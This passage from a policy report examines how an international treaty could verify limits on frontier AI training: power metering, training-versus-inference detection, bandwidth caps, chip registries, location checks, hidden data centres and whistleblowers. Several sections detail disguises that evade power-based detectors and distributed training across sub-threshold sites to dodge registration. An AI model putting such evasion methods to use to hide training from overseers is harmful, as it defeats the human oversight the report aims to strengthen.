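That is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. The worst case for the Verifier is a declared share of 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the earlier example, because a lower share leaves less declared work to conceal undeclared work and a higher share leaves less free time on the chip.

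A real Prover would probably hide less, because the operations that used the least energy in these measurements processed zeros, which are useless for training a model. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule of work that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The largest set of additional checks, which included re-running the declared work under the operating conditions the Verifier had observed, reduced the upper bound to 0.059.

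The table applies these shares to the data centres in the earlier example, assuming that their chips behave like an A100:

| Basis for the estimate | Hidden operations in 90 days, 10,000 chips | Hidden operations in 90 days, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 10 percent of the declared work | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Power meter alone, upper bound | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Power meter alone, schedule constructed by Kimpson and colleagues | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
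| Power meter with the most additional checks, upper bound | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

A power meter alone could therefore miss about as much work as the Prover declares. Even with the largest set of additional checks, the bound on missed work is higher than the 10 percent error assumed earlier. The measurements came from a single A100 and used the chip's own energy counter, so tests with external meters on whole clusters could give different results.

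Declaring padded or duplicated work adds to the error. A Prover could run a job once, declare it ten times and use the time saved for something else. It could also declare calculations that have no effect on the result and never run them. Baker and colleagues suggest searching declarations for near-duplicates and examining programs for useless calculations. They expect the useless calculations to be harder to find.

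### Telling training from inference by power use

If an agreement bans training in some data centres but allows inference, the Verifier only has to tell which of the two the chips are doing. Power use gives a good indication, because training alternates between calculating and updating the weights, while inference has no updates.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use during the weight update.

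They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against software that had learned from the other three. The software detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to only a few of the model's weights, and the software caught 48 to 88 percent of that training, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

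*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic to and from the chip. Across nine types of chip, the method distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised work. It also misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. The method needs no additional sensors, but the Prover's software delivers the readings, so the Prover could replace them with a recording of permitted work. An agreement could therefore rely on this method only if the chip protected the readings from tampering.

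One meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so their software looks for the strongest rhythm that changes gradually.

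The method developed by Kimpson and colleagues found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings from data centres doing inference. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so they combine evidence from many recordings before deciding.

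Of the eight methods tested for hiding training, only large changes in the amount of work between weight updates were very effective. The best version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. After a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs, with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. In an experiment on a model with 30 million parameters, this disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. A model that small is weak evidence of how much extra computation the disguise would require at the frontier.

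The Prover could also use batteries to smooth out its power use, which data centres may do anyway to protect the electricity grid. The Verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some permitted work, including inference on large batches of requests, makes power use fluctuate much as training does, so an alarm does not prove that the data centre is training a model.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful because it involves both. When the developers of the Beam model trained it this way, they used 3.9 to 5.4 chips for inference for every chip that updated the weights. A data centre that did only the inference would pass the test while contributing to a training run elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification a useful supplement, but too coarse to verify rules on particular kinds of training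 or use.

### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

An agreement could make large training runs impractical, rather than detect them, by slowing the connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Manufacturers could build chips into fixed groups, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to chips outside it. Alternatively, an adjustable cap could limit how fast an owner's chips exchange data, depending on what the owner has permission to do. The researchers also propose limiting how many chips can connect.

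A bandwidth cap would affect training much more than inference. Using Cankaya and colleagues' figures of 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about 200 bytes to send each token, a hypothetical group of 128 chips would need to send customers only 51 megabytes a second. That is about half of what a cap of 100 megabytes a second would allow.

To jointly train a model with 400 billion parameters, the groups would have to exchange about 800 gigabytes of gradients after every step, at two bytes per parameter. The exchange would take an eighth of a second at 50 gigabytes a second per chip, but 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, under the cap. The groups could therefore complete fewer than 1,000 steps in 90 days. A single group training alone for a year at 40 percent of capacity would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 2 percent of the 10²⁶ limit.

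The cap works only if groups have to exchange data often. Suppose a better method let each group train alone for three hours and then send a tenth as much data. Each exchange would take 800 seconds, so the groups would lose only about 7 percent of their time. Developers already have a commercial reason to invent such methods, because they want to train models across several data centres. States would have to lower the cap as the methods improved, until it began to interfere with inference.

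### Checking the monitoring devices

The Prover has to consider that a monitoring device could be used for spying or sabotage, such as copying model weights or shutting down the data centre during a crisis. The Verifier has to allow for the possibility that the Prover might replace the device with one that always reports compliance.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design for the devices, perhaps one that they develop together. The Prover would oversee their manufacture, scan them all and take apart a random sample. The Verifier could use suppliers it trusts, put the devices in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect some of the cases.

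Because sampling could miss a single altered device, the Prover also needs to control what the devices can send and receive. Keeping them off the internet would make it hard for the Verifier to extract secrets or send many devices a shutdown command at once. When inspectors collected data, the Prover's staff would accompany them and check how much they took.

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway lets each side check the other's equipment while it is running, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier. The Prover can then recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else was sent. For the random numbers in the packet headers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can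 use them to carry a message.

The risk of sabotage depends on how the device connects to the data centre. A clamp around a power cable cannot interrupt the current, and a passive splitter cannot change the data. The gateway has to forward every packet, so a fault or a hidden command could cut the data centre off. The Prover would want spare gateways and the right to bypass a broken one, but any bypass would need its own monitoring.

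Detailed measurements can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the design and even the weights of AI models from physical signals. Their probe took ten million readings a second, but keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected the results. The two sides could therefore agree on a sensor that cannot record the finer detail. A building's power meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less, but it would also give the Verifier less evidence against a Prover that disguises its work.

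The number of devices needed depends on how much error the states accept. Baker and colleagues think that keeping the error small might require a sensor or tap on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. If all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's catalogue were in racks of 72, putting one device on each rack would require about 280,000 devices.

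## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Checks on known machines cannot reveal a training run on machines the Verifier does not know about, just as inspections of declared sites missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. To find hidden machines, the Verifier can track chips from the factory or search the country for the data centres that house them. MIRI recommends relying mainly on tracking chips, because only a few companies make advanced chips and many data centres are never used to train AI.

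### Following chips from the factory

A chain of custody is the record of where a chip has been and who has held it, from factory to destruction. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier check the location and owner of a random sample of chips throughout their lives. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a registry to which owners must report every chip they hold, transfer or retire. Together, these proposals could work as follows:

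1. Inspectors at each factory count the finished chips and record an identifier for each one that is hard to copy.
2. Buyers report which chips they have received and where they keep them.
3. Owners report every sale and move.
4. When a chip wears out, the owner destroys it in front of an inspector or a camera, and the registry closes its entry.
5. The Verifier regularly picks chips from the registry and asks to see them.

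People who own only a few chips could be exempt from the registry. It would reveal less than records of what the chips computed, though it could help an enemy choose targets.

The Verifier has to witness the destruction of broken chips because a Prover could otherwise report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. Rahman cites Meta's figures for a training run on 16,384 H100s, in which hardware failed about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a million chips would have about 175,000 failures a year. If a tenth of these failures led to a chip being scrapped, more than 17,000 chips a year could leave the registry legitimately.

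The count would have to cover every producer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but the Verifier would still need access to the Chinese factories involved. Google's TPUs are a much larger source. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

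### Asking to see the chips

Suppose the registry lists a million chips and the Prover has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. If the Verifier picks 300 entries at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If the Prover had moved only 1,000 chips, the Verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one. Epoch AI's catalogue includes 20.2 million frontier chips. In a registry of that size, the Verifier would need about 6,050 checks for the same chance of finding one of 10,000 missing chips.

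To find missing chips, the Verifier has to select which chips to inspect from the registry. A sample taken from the racks includes only chips that are present, so it can reveal unregistered chips but not missing ones. The Verifier must also give too little notice for the Prover to bring a chip back, and the identifiers must be reliable enough that the Prover cannot substitute another chip. Checking 300 chips in one building is a weaker test than checking 300 across the country, because the missing chips may all have come from a different owner.

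Poor record-keeping would make the result harder to interpret. If honest owners cannot find one chip in 200, then 300 checks will turn up one or two missing chips even when nobody has cheated. A larger sample makes it easier to distinguish cheating from poor records. In 3,000 checks, poor records alone would account for about 15 missing chips, and hiding another 1 percent of the chips would raise the number to about 45.

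Shavit's inspection calculation covers a different violation, where chips stay where they should be but take part in a forbidden run. It depends on chips logging fingerprints of the weights they hold, a feature current chips lack. A custody check needs only an identifier, so it could start much sooner, but it can't establish what the chip computed. At Shavit's rate of a thousand chips per inspector per year, six or seven inspectors could make the 6,050 checks.

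### Counting the chips already sold

A factory count misses every chip sold before the count began. Baker and colleagues think the Verifier could perhaps still find out where many of these chips are and who owns them. It could start with the manufacturers' sales records, customs data and the owners' own declarations, and then compare the number of chips each owner should have with the number on site.

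Comparing a company's chip imports with the equipment at its sites can reveal missing chips. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison did not show where the other 50,000 or so were, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

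A single visit may not be enough to detect smuggling. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled to China.

Older chips will matter less if sales keep growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continued, chips sold in the registry's first two years would make up about 84 percent of all AI computing power ever sold. If an agreement stopped chip production, the older, uncounted chips would remain a large part of the total until they wore out.

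### What smuggling estimates say about the gap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

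Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the publicly alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seller handled, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips had been detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other published estimates are broadly similar, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on the CNAS estimate.

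Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest US smuggling indictment, about 80,000 chips were worth $2.5 billion. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 100,000 chips.

A small part of this supply would be enough for a serious violation. If a Prover assembled 5 percent of 660,000 H100s and used 40 percent of their capacity, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

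Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, since reselling them is legal in China. Under an agreement, China could find and declare them, but an American Verifier would have difficulty knowing whether the declaration was complete. Declarations of 400,000 and 1.2 million smuggled H100-equivalents would both fit Epoch AI's range. Owners might declare more if both governments promised not to punish them for how they got the chips.

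### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also report its own location. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the round-trip time and calculates the greatest possible distance.
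4. Servers elsewhere repeat the test, and the chip must be within range of all of them.

The formula is

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 kilometres from a server for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a chip registered in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore after 3 milliseconds, it is at most 450 kilometres from that server. An answer from the nearest part of China, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

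A slow reply is inconclusive. If it takes 15 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,250 kilometres away, so it could be in southern China, or in Malaysia on a slow connection. The possible area is larger because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. MIRI claims only that the method can find a chip's general location on Earth.

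This may be enough for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. A Verifier of an AI agreement would also need to know whether a chip in China was in its declared data centre or in a secret one 50 kilometres away. Telling the two apart would require keeping unexplained delay below a third of a millisecond. A server in another country could hardly do this, but one inside the declared data centre might.

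Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. MIRI identifies the chip's secret key as the weak point, because someone who extracted it could answer from an approved location while the chip was elsewhere. A Prover would gain less by switching the reports off, because it would be a warning sign if a large group of chips stopped reporting. Rahman adds that many chips already in use lack the firmware needed for such checks.

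### The US Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported that attaching it to the annual defence bill made passage much more likely, but that Congress still had to pass the whole package as of early December.

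The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks based on signal delay. A June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". An earlier committee draft defined this broadly enough to include on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Owners who knew the date could bring missing chips back before the audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the same reasoning as random sampling.

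In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

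The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and would make the chips easier to attack. In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring them.

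The act's main limitation for verifying an agreement is that it covers only chips outside the United States. It could help Americans find chips in other countries, but China would learn nothing from it about American data centres. A treaty that bound both states would also need chips to be tracked inside the United States.

### Searching for hidden data centres from outside

A Verifier that has lost track of some chips can look for the buildings that house them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reason to think this can work, which is that large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in large data centres. Rahman goes further, saying that a frontier-scale data centre cannot be hidden because it takes up too much space and uses too much electricity.

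How visible a site is depends on its size. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then

- 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as much as a large industrial plant
- 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes
- 16 chips need 22 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

Satellite images can show construction work, power lines and cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which infrared images can detect. But factories also use a lot of power and give off heat, so the Verifier has to look for sites whose consumption does not match their supposed purpose. A state can also withhold or falsify electricity records that it controls.

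Baker and colleagues are less confident than Rahman. They class satellite and infrared images, supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites as supplementary methods, because a determined state could evade each of them, for example by building underground or disguising the site. But a hidden site would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it. For its catalogue, Epoch AI could use public sources to identify facilities together holding only 15 percent of frontier chips, although most owners had no treaty-related reason to hide their facilities.

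Supplier, financial and customs records may provide other evidence. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and their manufacturers could tell the Verifier where they delivered them. Auditors could check whether a company's spending matches its declared projects. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Customs records are especially useful because two countries record the same shipment. In the Malaysian case, the discrepancy was visible because only one country's figures were low.

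A Prover could also hide chips inside a data centre the Verifier already knows about, where heat and power use are expected. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its plans during construction. An electricity meter for the whole site would also make extra chips harder to hide.

Finding a hidden data centre helps only if it happens in time. Suppose searches from outside have a 25 percent chance each year of finding one with 10,000 H100s, so that it would stay hidden for a median of 2.4 years. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent of capacity would take about 290 days, giving the Verifier about a 20 percent chance of finding the site during the run. If construction took 18 months and was equally visible, the chance of finding the site before the run ended would be 48 percent. The 25 percent figure is invented because no AI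 agreement has yet given states a reason to hide data centres, so there is no record from which to estimate the real one.

### Training across many small sites

Outside searches would be much less useful if a Prover could train one model across many small sites. Slow connections between sites normally make this impractical, but a family of methods called DiLoCo greatly reduces the data that sites must exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result.

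The largest published training run over the internet that Rahman identified in May 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half a percent of 10²⁶. The chips were computing for 94.5 percent of the time, so slow connections caused little delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published a month earlier, cited runs of up to 10 billion parameters. It calls distributed training the strongest argument against governing AI through computing power, and warns that frontier training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

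Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how far such methods could go. Its basic equation is

useful computation = computation performed × η

where η is the efficiency compared with training in one place. It is the product of several factors. Long intervals between exchanges typically cost 2 to 10 percent, and compressing the data that sites exchange costs about 1 percent. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data, which leaves 15 to 90 percent of the computation useful. If the three factors were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.40, η would be 0.36, and the Prover would need almost three times as much computing as a single data centre would.

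Small sites also have less memory, so they can hold only smaller models. The Prover then trains a small model on more data than is efficient, and the result is worse than a model trained efficiently with the same total computation. Rahman therefore also estimates how much computation a run with an efficient balance of model size and data would need to produce an equally good model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from MIRI's researchers, would ban initial training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman's estimates for runs made up of sites below that size are:

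| Useful computation | Efficiency η | Ordinary run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold without using a site large enough to register. This is a serious weakness for the 10²⁴ limit, because a private company could easily afford the $1.6 million needed. The result is less alarming at 10²⁶, because the Prover would spend $3.8 billion on a model that an ordinary run could match with about a fifth of the permitted computation. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh in milder cases, because developers often train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

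These figures are extrapolations, because the experiments behind the efficiency factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, while Rahman applies the factors to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes the developer has enough high-quality data. Rahman regards the conclusion about existing thresholds as robust but the numbers above 10²⁶ as very uncertain.

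An agreement could itself make slow, scattered training more attractive. A developer gains nothing from a very long run if a later one with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Rahman estimates the longest worthwhile run as

1 ÷ (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

This is about four and a half months at today's rates, and would be about two years under an agreement that greatly slowed all three. The longer period would give the Prover more time to train, but also give the Verifier more time to find the sites.

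### Countermeasures and their limits

A limit on the total number of chips an owner controls could prevent training spread across many sites, which a limit on the size of each site cannot. Enforcing it would require a registry of chips. Scattered training also needs more chips than training in one place, so random checks against the registry would be more likely to detect it. If a Prover took 10,000 chips from a registry of a million, it would take about 300 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. If scattered training required 25,000 chips, it would take about 120.

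Rahman rated six countermeasures against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registering sites by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
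| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

The last column matters most for an agreement between states, and no countermeasure in it rates above medium. Rahman argues that combining several countermeasures would restore the Verifier's ability to detect such training. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about whistleblowers, because a scattered operation needs many accomplices.

Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would affect everyone and a state could get around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who find restrictions on connections between chips "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. This weakens the case for the bandwidth caps that O'Gara and colleagues propose. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that even a small undeclared share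 of a developer's computing power might matter for reinforcement learning.

The draft agreement originally used only a group's speed to define which groups of chips must be registered. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a change that also requires registration of any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change would not prevent evasion, but both MIRI and Rahman say it would force an evader to use about five times as many sites. MIRI said in April that the evader's costs would nearly double, while Rahman's paper a month later gives an increase of roughly 50 percent for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

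More sites mean more chances of discovery. If each of 1,000 sites had only a 0.1 percent chance of discovery each year, the Verifier would have an 86 percent chance of finding at least one within two years, assuming the chances were independent. However, a site below the registration threshold might be legal on its own, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. Some newer methods also allow training to continue after a site is lost, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across all the suspected sites instead of visiting them one at a time.

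## Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A secret data centre needs people to build, supply, guard and run it, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers of verification on this: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, so states could start using them quickly. Their reliability is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

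Staff can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally takes several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A Prover that wanted to plant a weakness in the design would therefore have to involve or deceive many people. To break the security of its own chips, it would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, so a Verifier might be able to reach most of the leading ones.

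### How a whistleblower could report safely

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their reports help it collect. It awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Someone who wants to report a breach of an AI agreement has a harder problem, because the government that broke the rule may be filming their office and tampering with their computer. Encrypted messages do not protect a person whom a camera is watching. Baker and colleagues therefore propose private meetings in a building that the Verifier guards:

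1. The two states agree what counts as a violation and what staff may reveal. Staff may describe a violation, but may not hand over models, data or code.
2. The Prover lists the people who work on the relevant projects. The Verifier compares the list with publications and social media, and checks that each person has the knowledge their job requires.
3. The Prover regularly sends these people to the Verifier's office, which is near their workplace. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the length of a visit gives nobody away.
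4. An inspector asks each person in private whether they know of a violation, and lets them check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work.
5. If someone reports a violation, the Verifier investigates and pays a reward only when independent evidence confirms the report.

Having employees check the declaration helps because they may hold incriminating information without realising it. An engineer whose team used 4,000 chips in March would notice if the declaration said 1,000. The employee reads the declaration on a computer that both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The Verifier takes away only a hash of the declaration, which it uses to confirm that the Prover made the same claims elsewhere.

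The Prover could leave people off the list or send impostors, but everyone involved in the deception could then expose it. Some companies, such as TSMC with its roughly 100,000 employees, are too large for every employee to visit, so the Verifier would have to choose the most relevant ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone whose government would punish their relatives.

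### Interviews and national intelligence

Interviews are meant to uncover information that people are trying to hide. If inspectors separately ask two engineers how long a training run took and get different answers, they have a reason to investigate. Accomplices can rehearse their answers, although a large group may struggle to lie consistently. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit.

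To protect the Prover's secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit inspectors to agreed questions. The Prover could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had kept to them, but a whistleblower would then have to lie convincingly about the meeting. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. An overseen interview could still expose inconsistencies, but few people would use it to accuse their government.

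Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because states could abuse them. Scher includes polygraphs as an additional screening method. The CIA and the NSA require them for their staff, but scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

Intelligence agencies do not need the Prover's cooperation. They can recruit insiders, intercept messages, break into computers and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could also run sting operations, in which agents pretend to represent a secret project and see which researchers or chip owners offer to help.

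Baker and colleagues would leave intelligence gathering to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because an international agency with the power to spy would expose every member to a new risk. States with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other's violations. However, a third state would find it hard to check an accusation based on secret sources. Even so, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

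### How many people have to stay silent

Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each reports it with probability p before the project ends. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula is the same as for random sampling, with people in place of records. To get a rough idea of n, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models from 2023 and 2024. They found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who would know something, such as data centre builders. The table adds a hypothetical group of 30.

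| People who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (hand-picked group) | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 94% | 25% | 3% |
| 529 (Llama 3) | 99.5% | 41% | 5% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | more than 99.9% | 71% | 12% |

If a state cut the group from 287 people to 30 and picked staff who were a tenth as likely to report, the chance that at least one person would report would fall from 94 percent to 3 percent. To raise that chance back to 90 percent, the Verifier would have to offer protections and rewards that made each of the 30 people about 7 percent likely to report.

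The chance that someone reports also depends more on the few people most likely to speak than on the average employee. One engineer with a 20 percent chance of reporting adds as much to it as 223 colleagues with a 0.1 percent chance each, but a state would design its security checks to exclude that engineer.

People do not decide independently whether to report, either. If there is a 40 percent chance that the state has frightened everyone into silence, the chance of a report cannot exceed 60 percent, however many people know.

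Some violations require more people than others. To misuse a known data centre, a Prover needs researchers, officials and some of the staff who manage the computers. Building and running a hidden one also requires construction workers, suppliers, guards and accountants, though many of them might not know what the building is for.

Honest mistakes also increase with the number of people involved. If one employee in a thousand misunderstands something harmless and reports it, a project of Gemini's size would produce about one false report. The Verifier would need other ways to confirm such reports, such as inspecting the site or re-running the suspicious work.

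### Checking restrictions on research

Staff-based methods matter most for rules on research, because chip monitoring can miss early-stage research. Scher studies how to verify the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban work likely to improve the most advanced AI. The ban could cover research on general-purpose AI and perhaps on chip design. States might also ban research that would weaken verification, such as better methods for training across many small sites. Scher does not settle exactly which research should be banned.

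A study cited by Scher found that developers had created around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Researchers need more chips later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The number of people with the necessary skills is also limited. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, within a range from thousands to tens of millions.

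Scher selected 28 methods from a longer list and informally judged their benefits and drawbacks. The table shows the ones Scher rates as especially useful.

| What the Verifier is looking for | Most useful methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering | Research needs few chips, so it leaves little physical evidence |
| Banned work at declared AI developers | AI systems that screen code and monitor what people ask models to do | Staff can disguise their work, and inspectors cannot easily tell whether the screening covers everything |
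| New methods in large training runs | Automated review of training code on monitored chips | Runs in secret data centres escape review |

The last method could detect a project that the others had missed. A secret laboratory might invent a better training technique using a few chips but need a large, monitored data centre to make full use of it. If the training code there contained an important technique that nobody had published or declared, inspectors could ask where it came from.

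Other proposals follow existing practice more closely. Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as US government inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Several employees could sign regular statements that their company was doing no banned research, which would be cheap but ineffective against a skilled cheat. An international judge, appointed with the host state's consent, could approve searches of buildings and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows short-notice inspections that a state may not refuse, but no state has requested one.

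Much of a ban's effect might come from discouraging people from attempting the research. Scher guesses that criminalizing it would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of the earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even 1 percent could be dangerous if it consisted of one well-funded state project.

### Surveillance and academic freedom

Some of the 28 methods would intrude deeply on researchers, such as monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones, and official review of research plans and results. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could harm permitted work by applying the rules badly. Baker and colleagues are similarly concerned that verification could concentrate information and power.

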